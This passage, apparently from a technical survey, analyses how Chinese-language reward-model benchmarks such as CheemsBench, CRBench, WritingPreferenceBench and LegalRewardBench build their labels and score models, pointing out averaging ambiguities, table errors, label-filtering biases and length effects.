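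Training on vote shares is not enough for a reward model to identify pairs that divide people, however. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref's majority labels and on all the individual votes, which has the same effect as training on vote shares. Accuracy was similar, at 66.3% and 64.8% respectively, and both models did slightly worse than chance at telling pairs that divided people from pairs on which they agreed. Reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer matched that accuracy and were better at spotting division, but they still rated a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random agreed one only about 60% of the time.

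Reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer cannot learn the average and spread of those scores from pairwise choices alone. Doubling every average and spread, for example, leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses coarse quality labels to fix the scale, and the 0-to-5 scores that CheemsBench annotators already give would be labels of that type. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) instead learns a few shared scoring functions and gives each annotator a personal mixture of them, which requires data that records who made each judgement.

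CheemsBench has only one or two judgements per pair, which is too few for useful vote shares. Apart from declared ties, the share can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Ten judgements on every pair would take about 33 triples per prompt instead of five, or roughly 2,100 days of annotation instead of 312. Collecting the extra votes only for creative writing, advice and similar prompts would take less time. Prompts where a fact or a calculation can show which response is better could keep a single agreed ranking.

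## How reward models are scored against the CheemsBench rankings

CheemsBench stores one ranking with ties for each prompt, whereas a reward model produces scores or verdicts on pairs. Wen and colleagues therefore split each ranking into pairs and check how many pairs the reward model orders the same way. The best existing models they tested ordered about three-quarters of the pairs correctly, and got every pair right on about a third of the prompts.

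### From a ranking to pairs

The ranking C > A = B = D > E from the earlier example leaves seven pairs to score. A reward model can put the tied answers A, B and D in any order without losing a point.

Malik and colleagues are stricter in the Ties domain of RewardBench 2. They check whether the score gap between correct and wrong answers is wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. This is fair because they know the correct answers are equally correct. CheemsBench's algorithm can tie answers of very different quality, so a similar penalty there would punish some reward models for detecting a real difference.

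### Accuracy, exact match and the overall score

The accuracy formula is the same as RewardBench's, with N now counting the pairs from all the rankings. Exact match is the share of prompts for which the reward model orders every pair correctly:

$$\text{exact match} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\left[\bigwedge_{k}\left(r_w^{j,k} > r_l^{j,k}\right)\right]$$

M is the number of prompts, k runs over the pairs from prompt j, r_w and r_l are the scores of the preferred answer and the other one, and ⋀ means that all the inequalities must hold.

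Suppose the human ranking is A > B > C > D > E, and a reward model scores the answers 2.1, 1.4, 0.2, 0.5 and −1.0. It ranks C and D the wrong way round and gets the other nine pairs right, so its accuracy on this prompt is 90% and it fails exact match. If it then gets all seven pairs right on the prompt with three tied answers, its accuracy over both prompts is 16 out of 17, or 94%, and its exact match is 50%.

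Neither accuracy nor exact match depends on where in the ranking a mistake falls. A reward model that swaps the top two responses gets the same accuracy as one that swaps the bottom two, and both fail exact match. In best-of-N sampling, though, swapping the top two gives the user the second-best response, while swapping the bottom two does no harm.

The overall score is the plain average of four numbers, accuracy and exact match on each of the two subsets:

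$$\text{overall} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{Open}} + \text{exact}_{\text{Open}} + \text{acc}_{\text{Human}} + \text{exact}_{\text{Human}}}{4}$$

The formulas pool all the pairs or prompts, but Wen and colleagues add that they average the results from different categories, which can change the scores. If a reward model gets 80% of 900 reasoning pairs right and 60% of 100 safety pairs, its pooled accuracy is 78%, but the average of the two categories is 70%. Wen and colleagues do not say whether they average over the main categories or over the many subcategories, some of which must contain only a few prompts, so anyone who recomputes a score from the public data would have to guess which they used.

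Papers also treat equal scores differently. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives half a point when both answers in a pair get the same score. CheemsBench gives nothing, because the preferred answer must score strictly higher. A reward model that scores every answer identically therefore gets 50% under the first rule and zero under the second.

Discriminative models rarely give two different answers identical scores, so the rule hardly affects them. It could affect generative models if they were allowed to declare a tie. The prompt GPT-4o used for labelling allows the verdict C, for no clear difference, but Wen and colleagues do not say whether the generative models they tested could also answer C, or how they counted it. If C counted as a mistake, a model that answered C would score worse than one that guessed, since a guess would be right about half the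 time.

### What guessing earns

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, but its exact match rate depends on ties in the human ranking. Five answers have 120 possible orders, so random scores match a ranking without ties once in 120 tries on average. Ties make several orders acceptable. For C > A = B = D > E, a reward model must put C first and E last but can arrange the other three in any of six ways, so random scores have a 6 in 120 chance of matching, or 5%.

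A generative model that judges each pair separately has a lower chance, because random verdicts on ten pairs usually contradict one another. The table compares random scores with coin-flip verdicts:

| Ties in the human ranking | Pairs | Random scores | Coin-flip verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| One group of two | 9 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Two groups of two | 8 | 3.3% | 0.4% |
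| One group of three | 7 | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| A group of three and a group of two | 6 | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| One group of four | 4 | 20.0% | 6.3% |

Three of the discriminative models that Wen and colleagues tested performed close to chance, with accuracy between 0.47 and 0.51 on both subsets. Their exact match was between 0.093 and 0.111, more than ten times the rate expected from random scores if every ranking were complete.

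These results also suggest how the ties are spread. The pair counts fit two extremes, one where nearly every prompt has three tied answers and one where 70% of prompts have a complete ranking and the rest have no pairs. Random scores would give an exact match of about 5% in the first case. In the second, they would give less than 1%, or about 31% if every prompt without pairs counted as a match. The weak models' results of around 10% fall between these, so the actual spread of ties is probably between the two extremes. For example, if 56% of prompts had one tied pair and 44% had four tied answers, the average would be 6.8 pairs and random scores would give an exact match of just under 10%.

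This is a rough inference, because a reward model can have 50% accuracy without scoring at random. One that always scores the longer answer higher would order every pair correctly on some prompts and every pair incorrectly on others. Its exact match could be well above that of random scores, so this length bias is easier to rule out than random scoring.

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy and an exact match of about 10%, for an overall score of about 0.30. The three weak models scored from 0.288 to 0.299. An overall score of 0.5 is therefore well above chance, even though 0.5 is chance level for accuracy alone.

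### Prompts on which all five answers tie

A prompt on which all five answers tie has no surviving pairs, so it does not affect accuracy. Its effect on exact match depends on how the program handles it, which Wen and colleagues do not explain. A program that followed the formula literally would give every reward model a match on such a prompt, because a statement about every member of an empty list is true by mathematical convention. Python's usual function for this check also returns "true" for an empty list. A program that grouped the surviving pairs by prompt would skip it.

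The published scores limit how much the treatment of fully tied prompts could matter. If these prompts count as matches, every reward model's exact match score must be at least as high as their share of the benchmark. The lowest published score is 0.093 on the Open Prompt subset and 0.080 on the Human Instruction subset, the latter from a model that the team trained on the small Zhihu dataset. In that case, at most about 9% of Open Prompt prompts and 8% of Human Instruction prompts can be fully tied. These limits are approximate because the scores are averaged over categories.

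In the worst case, a reward model with an exact match of 0.329 on Open Prompt would score only about 0.26 on the prompts that have any pairs. The order of the models would hardly change, since each would get the same automatic matches on prompts without pairs.

### Scores from early 2025

Wen and colleagues tested 23 existing discriminative models and 13 generative ones, most of them from 2024, along with their own CheemsRM, a discriminative model trained on CheemsPreference. The table shows a selection.

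| Reward model | Type | Open Prompt accuracy | Open Prompt exact match | Human Instruction accuracy | Human Instruction exact match | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheemsRM | Discriminative | 0.857 | 0.508 | 0.832 | 0.431 | 0.657 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Discriminative | 0.754 | 0.329 | 0.748 | 0.311 | 0.535 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | Generative | 0.755 | 0.320 | 0.731 | 0.258 | 0.516 |
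| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Discriminative | 0.750 | 0.317 | 0.722 | 0.271 | 0.515 |
| CompassJudger-1-14B-Instruct | Generative | 0.745 | 0.327 | 0.692 | 0.239 | 0.501 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Discriminative | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.700 | 0.259 | 0.491 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Generative | 0.734 | 0.306 | 0.678 | 0.229 | 0.487 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Generative | 0.685 | 0.244 | 0.610 | 0.153 | 0.423 |
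| GPT-3.5-turbo | Generative | 0.616 | 0.143 | 0.572 | 0.113 | 0.361 |
| GRM-gemma2-2B-rewardmodel-ft | Discriminative | 0.471 | 0.093 | 0.480 | 0.110 | 0.288 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was the best existing model overall. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, the best generative model, was level with it on public prompts and slightly behind on users' prompts. The public Open Prompt subset has 1,146 prompts, so accuracy on it probably has a standard error of around one percentage point, and the 0.001 difference between the two models is too small to be meaningful. Most of the leading models are too close together to rank with much confidence.

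CheemsRM is about ten points ahead of the other leading models on public prompts and eight on users' prompts, far more than chance would explain. On an average Open Prompt item with 6.8 pairs, it gets about one pair wrong, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gets about 1.7 wrong. Annotators from the team that built the benchmark also labelled part of CheemsRM's training data, which probably explains much of its lead. Its score still shows that a reward model can predict at least 85% of the Open Prompt pairs, so disagreement among annotators cannot explain why the other leading models reached only 75%.

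Exact match is higher than one would expect from the accuracy figures. A reward model with an independent 75.4% chance of getting each of seven pairs right would get all seven right 14% of the time, but Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's exact match rate was 33%. Part of the difference comes from prompts with many ties and therefore few pairs. Scores also have to be consistent, so a model that correctly scores A above B and B above C must score A above C. Some prompts are easy, perhaps because one answer is excellent and another is garbled.

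Weak generative models had a lower exact match than discriminative models of similar accuracy, as expected from the table of guessing rates. On users' prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an accuracy of 0.637 and an exact match of 0.163, while the discriminative RM-Gemma-2B had 0.633 and 0.205. The gap mostly disappears among stronger models. On the same prompts, CompassJudger-1-14B-Instruct and the discriminative Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B had almost equal accuracy and the same exact match, 0.239.

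Fine-tuning a language model to judge seems to help more than making it larger. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.485 overall, above both the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.372) and its 70-billion-parameter version (0.423). CompassJudger's 14-billion-parameter model did slightly better than its 32-billion one.

Training data mattered at least as much. Wen and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on each of 13 preference datasets. Accuracy on the Open Prompt subset ranged from 0.463 with the Zhihu data to 0.768 with the English UltraFeedback data. The UltraFeedback model's four scores average 0.544, which would rank it just ahead of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B.

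### Two sets of figures for GPT-4o

The paper's main table and the fuller one in its appendix print different results for GPT-4o:

| Where | Open Prompt accuracy | Open Prompt exact match | Human Instruction accuracy | Human Instruction exact match | Printed overall | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main table | 0.640 | 0.163 | 0.727 | 0.300 | 0.457 | 0.4575 |
| Appendix table | 0.727 | 0.300 | 0.667 | 0.203 | 0.457 | 0.474 |

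The main table lists GPT-4o's scores of 0.727 and 0.300 under Human Instruction, while the appendix lists them under Open Prompt. The appendix is probably right, because all but two of the 36 existing models did better on public prompts than on users' prompts, and both exceptions scored close to chance. The main table would make GPT-4o a third exception, by nearly nine points. In the appendix, its results are similar to those of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 0.734 on public prompts and 0.678 on users' prompts.

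But the printed overall score matches only the figures in the main table. The team may have swapped the two subsets in that table, later replaced the Human Instruction result in the appendix and forgotten to update the average. This is a guess that nothing in the paper confirms. Wen and colleagues left both rows unchanged in the conference version.

The error has little effect on the ranking, since GPT-4o is sixth among the generative models with either average, behind Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B and ahead of ByteDance's Doubao-pro-128k. But the error matters to anyone who quotes GPT-4o's accuracy on one subset, because the Open Prompt figures differ by almost nine points.

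### Easier and harder categories

On public prompts, the leading reward models did well on reasoning but worse on knowledge, language and safety. On users' prompts, they did best on reasoning and complex instructions but poorly on understanding, which covers tasks such as summarising, translating and extracting information. Wen and colleagues conclude that reward models judge answers more accurately when a prompt has a fairly definite right answer.

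That explanation fits reasoning, and to some extent complex instructions, where a reward model can often check whether an answer did what the user asked. It fits understanding less well, since an extracted date or name is as clearly right or wrong as an algebra result. Perhaps most of the twelve models that supplied the answers can summarise a text competently, which leaves smaller differences to detect. The annotators may also have agreed less about these answers. A conflict ratio for each category would help separate poor reward models from uncertain labels, but the team published only one ratio per subset.

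The category results appear only in a chart of nine models, which doesn't print the values. Its scale runs from 0.65 to 0.85 for public prompts and from 0.55 to 0.80 for users' prompts, so the leading models did better than guessing even in their weakest categories.

Wen and colleagues attribute the lower scores on users' prompts to unfamiliar material. But CheemsRM, which was trained on instructions from a similar source, still lost 2.5 points of accuracy and 7.7 points of exact match on them, so the prompts themselves are probably harder. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, without that advantage, lost only 0.6 points of accuracy.

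### No published scores for newer models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published CheemsBench scores for a newer reward model, although scores in an appendix or a company's technical report would be easy to miss. The public leaderboard therefore still dates from early 2025 and includes no recent generative model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. GPT-4o's result is not a good guide to how well current language models judge Chinese answers.

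Running a newer model would be easy, since the data are public and a discriminative model needs to produce only 12,460 scores. Comparing its results with the published ones would be harder, because a tester would have to know how the team averaged over categories, whether fully tied prompts counted as matches and what instructions the generative models received. The team also used commercial models through their companies' interfaces without naming the versions, so nobody can be sure of repeating the GPT-4o test exactly. The simplest solution would be to run an open model such as Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B first and check that the program reproduces its four published figures.

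## Chinese benchmarks built from single pairs of responses

CheemsBench needs a merging algorithm because several annotators judge the same five answers. CRBench, WritingPreferenceBench and LegalRewardBench store only preference pairs, so they have no rankings to build or cycles to resolve. The hard part is choosing which two answers to pair. In CRBench and LegalRewardBench, language models did most of the choosing and people checked the result. In WritingPreferenceBench, people scored the answers themselves.

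### How language models made the CRBench pairs

The *COIG-P* team took the CRBench pairs from its own million-pair training dataset. The version published in March 2026 describes how the team made that dataset.

1. Collect Chinese questions from the websites Baidu Zhidao, Baidu Tieba and Zhihu, from civil-service aptitude tests, and from English datasets translated into Chinese. Remove near-duplicates, have the language model Qwen2-72B score the questions out of ten, and drop those below six. This left 92,784 questions.
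2. Have fifteen language models answer every question. They include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-V2, Doubao-Pro and Qwen-Max.
3. Pick one model at random from a pool of eight of those fifteen, and have it score the answers from 1 to 10. The scoring instructions differ by subject, so code has to run and a mathematics solution has to show its steps.
4. Discard answers that score below 5, form every possible pair from the rest, and keep the pairs with a wide enough gap in score.

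If four answers score 9, 6, 5 and 3, the dataset excludes the answer that scored 3. It keeps the 9–6 and 9–5 pairs but excludes the 6–5 pair because those scores differ by only one point. Fifteen answers can form 105 pairs, and the dataset has about 11 pairs per question, so it keeps roughly one in ten possible pairs.

The paper's text sets the minimum gap at two points, but its diagram keeps only gaps above two, which means at least three with whole-number scores. The team also states that no model scored its own answers, but all eight scorers had written answers. If one scorer handled a whole question, its own answer must have been scored by another model or dropped, and the paper does not explain this.

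According to the April 2025 preprint of *COIG-P*, the team sampled two random answers per question. The published account, in which the team formed all the pairs, fits the size of the dataset better, because sampling two answers once could give at most one pair per question.

To check the labels, the team had postgraduates review 240 random pairs. The postgraduates found that the chosen answer was correct and better than the rejected one in 90.8% of pairs. The rate was lowest for mathematics, at 85%.

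### Accepting or rejecting the machine's choice

For CRBench, the team hired three postgraduates, each responsible for two of the six subject areas. They reviewed pairs from a sample of 5,000 and accepted a pair if the question was well formed and avoided sensitive topics such as sex and politics, the chosen answer was correct, and it matched human preferences better than the rejected one. They stopped once they had accepted more than 1,000 pairs, ending with 1,040.

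The 5,000 pairs cannot have been a plain random sample of the training dataset, although the paper describes the selection as random. Logic questions make up 5.4% of that dataset, so a plain sample would contain about 270 logic pairs, but CRBench has 375. Chat makes up 70% of the dataset but only 12% of the benchmark. The team probably sampled each subject separately.

Annotators could leave out a pair if they thought the machine scorer had ranked it the wrong way round, but they could not reverse it. The criteria call the scorer's preferred answer "chosen", so the annotators evidently knew which answer it had preferred before they judged the pair. Because one person covered each subject, nobody can calculate how often two annotators would have agreed. The paper's description, "manually annotated", is accurate only in the sense that a person approved every pair.

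This filtering favours judges that make the same mistakes as the scorers. Suppose the scorers pick the answer people prefer in 90% of pairs, and the annotators discard the other 10%. A judge that matches people on 85% of all pairs, but on only a third of the discarded pairs because it shares most of the scorers' mistakes, is 91% accurate on the pairs that remain. A reward model that also matches people on 85% of all pairs, but makes mistakes unrelated to the scorers', stays at 85%. The benchmark therefore shows a six-point gap between two systems that are equally accurate on the full set of pairs.

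### CRBench scores

CRM, the team's own reward model, is a discriminative model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on *COIG-P* pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | All | Chat | Logic | Mathematics | Code | Role play | Novel writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1,040 | 129 | 375 | 274 | 101 | 80 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 96.1 | 88.3 | 72.6 | 98.0 | 93.8 | 91.4 |
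| Claude 3.5 | 74.1 | 86.8 | 74.7 | 61.7 | 92.1 | 75.0 | 70.4 |
| CRM | 69.7 | 79.1 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 92.1 | 43.8 | 63.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 65.9 | 86.8 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 90.1 | 53.8 | 49.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 55.7 | 62.0 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 55.6 | 34.1 | 54.9 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 34.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 76.0 | 52.0 | 49.3 | 78.2 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
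| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 44.1 | 58.9 | 44.3 | 42.0 | 46.5 | 41.3 | 27.2 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were both among the eight scorers, so they were partly tested against their own scores. The direct effect is limited. If each scorer handled an eighth of the questions and GPT-4o always agreed with itself, its accuracy on the rest would be 84.8%, about two points below the published figure. The same calculation gives 70.4% for Claude 3.5, hardly better than CRM. The effect of the filter is harder to bound, because the other scorers may have preferences close to GPT-4o's, and one of them is an earlier GPT-4 model.

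GPT-4o's results by subject look like agreement among machines. It matched the labels on 94% of the role-play pairs and 91% of the novel-writing pairs but only 73% of the mathematics pairs, where a judge can check the answer. If the labels recorded human taste in fiction and correctness in mathematics, one would expect GPT-4o to score higher in mathematics.

The scoring rules may explain part of this. The instructions for mathematics cap an answer with a wrong final result at 5 points, and the team discarded everything that scored under 5. The scorer therefore considered the final result correct in any rejected answer with 6 or more points. Some mathematics pairs presumably contain a full solution and a terse but correct one, and a judge that considers only the result has no reason to prefer either.

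CRM scores highest among the discriminative models, 3.8 points above RM-Mistral-7B. But logic and mathematics make up 62% of the pairs, and the lead would be 1.9 points if all six subjects counted equally. RM-Mistral-7B scores higher than CRM in chat and role play, and Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B scores higher in mathematics. CRM gets 35 of the 80 role-play pairs right, which is no better than guessing.

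CRM also had an advantage over the others because its training data came from the same eight scorers, scoring instructions and fifteen answer-writing models as the test. According to the preprint of *COIG-P*, the team trained it on half of the dataset and kept the rest for testing. The published version leaves this out, and neither version explains whether the team divided the data by question or by pair. If the team divided it by pair, CRM would have seen nearly every test question in training, along with some of the answers, since each question has about 11 pairs.

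In some subjects, several reward models did much worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, trained on data meant to offset judging biases, chose the answer labelled as better in 44 of 129 chat pairs, and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B did so in 22 of 81 novel-writing pairs. Scores this low mean that the models must consistently favour some trait that the labels count against, or disfavour one that the labels count for. Length is a plausible candidate, because the scoring instructions reward completeness, but the paper gives no average lengths for chosen and rejected answers.

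Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the best existing model on CheemsBench, scores ten points lower than RM-Mistral-7B on this benchmark. The two benchmarks evidently measure different things, even though both test agreement with human judgments of Chinese answers.

### How people scored creative writing

WritingPreferenceBench, which *Beyond Correctness* introduces, gives people a larger part.

Two creative-writing instructors drafted short outlines for 51 types of text in eight genres, from meeting minutes and product reviews to poetry, scripts, and kinds of Chinese popular fiction such as wuxia (martial arts) and xianxia (the pursuit of immortality). Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded each outline into a full prompt, and both instructors revised the prompts, usually three to five times, until they agreed. They adapted the Chinese prompts to Mandarin writing conventions. Twenty language models then wrote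 five answers to every prompt, and an automatic screen removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt.

Seven native Mandarin speakers judged the Chinese answers, and four other people judged the English ones. All of them came from a professional annotation service, passed a test in critiquing creative texts, and completed eight hours of training. They scored answers from 0 to 3, with 0 for unusable, 1 for formulaic or flawed, 2 for competent but predictable, and 3 for creative and good enough to publish. *Beyond Correctness* describes this as one overall score, but *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, which reuses some of the pairs, reports that the annotators scored creativity, style and emotional resonance separately.

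A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators favoured the same answer, the scores differed by at least one point, and nothing else, such as a large difference in length, could explain the preference.

The two-out-of-three rule can exclude only pairs on which at least one annotator gave both answers the same score, because if all three prefer one answer or the other, at least two must agree. Most of the filtering therefore comes from the required one-point gap between average scores. A pair can pass even when the annotators disagree. If they gave one answer 3, 3 and 1 and the other 1, 1 and 2, the averages would differ by exactly one point, although the third annotator preferred the answer with the lower average.

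The makers measured annotator agreement at the end of training but did not publish it, so readers cannot estimate the highest accuracy to expect on this benchmark.

### Whether the pairs differ only in style

The paper describes the answers as matched for correctness and length, but its own statistics cast doubt on both claims. In the Chinese part, preferred answers average 1,874 words and rejected ones 1,458, a difference of 28%. A few very long answers account for much of that, since the medians are 1,341 and 1,219. In the English part, preferred answers are 73% longer on average. A reward model that favors longer answers could therefore score higher on this benchmark. On CheemsBench, the rejected answers are slightly longer.

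The rejected Chinese answers also average only 1.1 on the four-level scale. Under the guideline, a score of 1 means that an answer "exhibits significant issues", such as being written in a different language from the one requested or using awkward or needlessly technical words. Annotators also had to consider grammar, word counts and the accuracy of facts in non-fiction. Many Chinese pairs therefore probably match good writing with visibly clumsy writing, which should make them easier to judge than pairs of well-written answers in different styles.

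### Checking the reported averages

*Beyond Correctness* gives three headline figures. Sequence-based reward models, its name for discriminative ones, average 52.7%. Language models judging without special training (zero-shot judges) average 53.9%, and generative reward models that reason before their verdict reach 81.8%. The paper's tables allow a recalculation, with Chinese and English weighted equally:

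| Type | Models | Headline figure | Chinese | English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 53.1% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| Zero-shot judges | 14 | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.5% | 53.7% |
| Reasoning generative reward models | 3 | 81.8% | 62.1% | 67.0% | 64.6% |

The abstract's figure for discriminative models is correct, and its figure for judges is nearly right. The 81.8% is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The abstract compares this best result with two group averages, which implies a gap of 29 points. When all three figures are averages, the gap is about 12 points, and 9 in Chinese.

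The English figures have another problem, probably because someone copied most of a row by mistake. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, two discriminative models of different sizes from different developers, have the same English average and identical English results in seven of the eight genres. Their Chinese results differ, so this error does not affect the Chinese average.

The results for Chinese alone cover a wide range:

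| Model | Type | Chinese accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative reward model | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zero-shot judge | 62.7% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative reward model | 62.6% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Zero-shot judge | 62.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | Zero-shot judge | 56.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Discriminative | 55.6% |
| AceMath-7B | Discriminative | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Discriminative | 51.2% |
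| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative reward model | 50.3% |
| OpenAI o3 (high effort) | Zero-shot judge | 42.0% |

The makers conclude that judging style probably requires a model to reason before it answers, but the evidence for this is thin. All three generative reward models belong to one family, RM-R1, and one of them does about as well as guessing in Chinese. Several of the zero-shot judges also reason at length, including o3, which came last. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B clearly does well on this test, but its training data may matter as much as its reasoning, and three models are too few to separate the two effects.

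### Judges that disagree with the annotators consistently

Few of the discriminative models and judges are guessing, even though the makers call their averages indistinguishable from chance. With 600 Chinese pairs, a model that guesses will usually score within four points of 50%. RM-Mistral-7B scores above that range, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores far above it. OpenAI's o3 scores well below it, which means that it tends to prefer the answers the annotators rejected. The averages are near 50% because they combine scores above and below it.

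The same pattern is clearer by genre. On Chinese fiction, all 14 judges scored above 50%, with an average of 66%. On Chinese promotional writing, which includes advertisements, speeches and social media posts, all 14 scored below 50%, with an average of 38%. The same judges averaged 60% on the English promotional pairs.

So the judges agree with each other about what makes good Chinese promotional copy, but the annotators disagree with them. One possible reason is that the guideline marks down rigid templates, such as a subheading at the start of every paragraph. Chat models often write that way and may rate such writing highly. Another possibility is that the seven annotators had tastes in advertising that few other Chinese readers share. More annotators, rather than a bigger reward model, would help decide between these explanations.

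Results for the smaller genres mean very little. Accuracies in Chinese poetry are nearly all multiples of one eleventh (18.2%, 54.5%, 81.8%), so there must be just 11 poetry pairs. The same reasoning gives 11 pairs for scripts and 13 for role play. The makers report at least 20 pairs per category in each language, but 51 categories of 20 would need 1,020 Chinese pairs, and the benchmark has 600. The abstract illustrates instability with individual models ranging from 18.2% to 81.8%. These figures match the lowest and highest scores among the discriminative models in Chinese poetry, which correspond to two and nine pairs right out of 11. Random guessing would get two or fewer right about once in 30 attempts, and the two results tables contain more than 300 entries.

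### Legal questions with labels that people confirmed

*LegalRewardBench*, from October 2026, mainly covers Chinese law and has 1,331 pairs from 41 kinds of task, such as reciting a statute, predicting a sentence and drafting an indictment. Like CRBench, it combines machine and human judgement in its labels, but its human annotators had more independence than CRBench's.

The team at Harbin Institute of Technology, the company ModelBest and the University of Osaka started with a reference answer for every question. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote marking criteria, and about 30 language models wrote answers. Fixed rules scored statute recitation and sentence prediction. For example, a predicted prison term loses one point out of 100 for each month it is off. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the other tasks, which make up 86% of the final pairs. The team selected pairs in which the better answer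 led by at least 10% and ranked in the top half.

Five master's students in law checked the pairs, which took 560 hours, or about 25 minutes for each pair kept. They were told to choose the better answer rather than approve a choice already made. The team kept a pair only if the student's choice matched the automatic scorer's. As with CRBench, this removes every pair the scorer got wrong, but the students at least judged the answers themselves.

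For the writing tasks only, the students also saw Gemini's reasons for its scores, because the prompts were so long (over 6,000 characters or words on average). In a double-blind check on 5% of the pairs, two people agreed 79% of the time overall, but 96% of the time on writing. Drafting a defence pleading seems the least likely task to produce near-total agreement, so the agreement was probably high because both people had seen Gemini's reasons. The check covered only about 67 pairs if 5% is exact, so the figures for single task types are rough.

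The same check found that human choices matched the automatic labels in 80% of cases, or 86% excluding ties. About one label in seven is open to dispute if the team drew the sample from the finished benchmark, but the finished labels should be more reliable if it drew the sample before the students' filter.

| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General language model | 86.9% |
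| GPT-5.5 | General language model | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | General language model | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Generative, trained to judge | 78.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Discriminative | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | General language model | 74.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B | Generative, trained to judge | 68.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Discriminative | 67.0% |

Recent general models score highest, and the best of them agrees with the labels about as often as the students did. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, apparently the same model that led on creative writing by more than ten points, scores near the bottom, so its advantage in creative writing does not carry over to law.

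Some of the models' errors come from a lack of legal knowledge. Adding the reference answer to the input raised Claude Opus 4.7 to 91.8% and Qwen3-14B from 77.8% to 86.1%. Specialist training helped less. Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% when simply instructed to judge. After training on 39,000 legal pairs labelled by GPT-5.2, it scored 73.0% as a discriminative model and 79.0% as a generative one.

Length is also a weakness here, since preferred answers are on average a third longer than rejected ones. In tasks that ask for a decision, such as predicting a sentence, they are nearly twice as long. The labels may still be correct, but a model that simply picked the longer answer would probably do well on those tasks.

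The team also asked five models to reason about the Chinese material in English instead of Chinese. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 1.3 points and Kimi K2.5 lost 2.3, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B gained slightly.

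## Translated benchmarks and the comparison with English

CheemsBench and the Chinese benchmarks built from single pairs all needed new answers and new judgements. Translating an English benchmark and keeping its labels takes less work. It also lets researchers test a reward model on the same pair in two languages, which CheemsBench does not allow.

### RewardBench in 23 languages

For *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate RewardBench into 23 languages, including Chinese. People then checked the translations, and the team removed items that had several translation errors or made sense only in English. The removed items included a prompt asking for two words that rhyme with "moon" and another asking for corrections to an English sentence. The team also removed some technical items, such as questions about Excel functions, because the machine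 translations were poor.

Of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, 2,869 remained. Ordinary chat lost 62 of its 358 pairs and hard chat lost 49 of 456, while safety and reasoning together lost only five.

The benchmark also includes 400 pairs each for Chinese and German that test whether a reward model can pick the better of two translations. The pairs come from MAPLE, a dataset in which human translators scored five translations of each text from 1 to 6. Half of the Chinese pairs are translations from English to Chinese, and half are from Chinese to English. The English-to-Chinese pairs are the only ones in the benchmark with labels based on human judgments of Chinese text.

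To check whether the other labels were still correct after translation, the team asked native speakers to choose between the answers in a sample of pairs. The team reports results for Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish, but not for Chinese. The speakers agreed with the original labels 80 to 87% of the time before the team refined the data, and 94 to 98% afterwards. Most disagreements came from safety items, where speakers preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The team treated these choices as errors, discussed them with the speakers and updated the labels to fit what the items were meant to test. The later figures therefore partly measure how well the speakers understood the task.

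*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) describes M-RewardBench as professionally translated by people. However, Gureja and colleagues, who created the benchmark, report that it was machine-translated with human filtering, and *mR3* (2025), which introduces a family of multilingual reward models, gives the same account.

### What translation loses

About half of M-RewardBench's general pairs (1,430 of 2,869) are reasoning items, mostly code and mathematics. A reward model can often find the bug in a program without understanding much of the Chinese around it, so about half of the benchmark's Chinese score depends only loosely on understanding Chinese.

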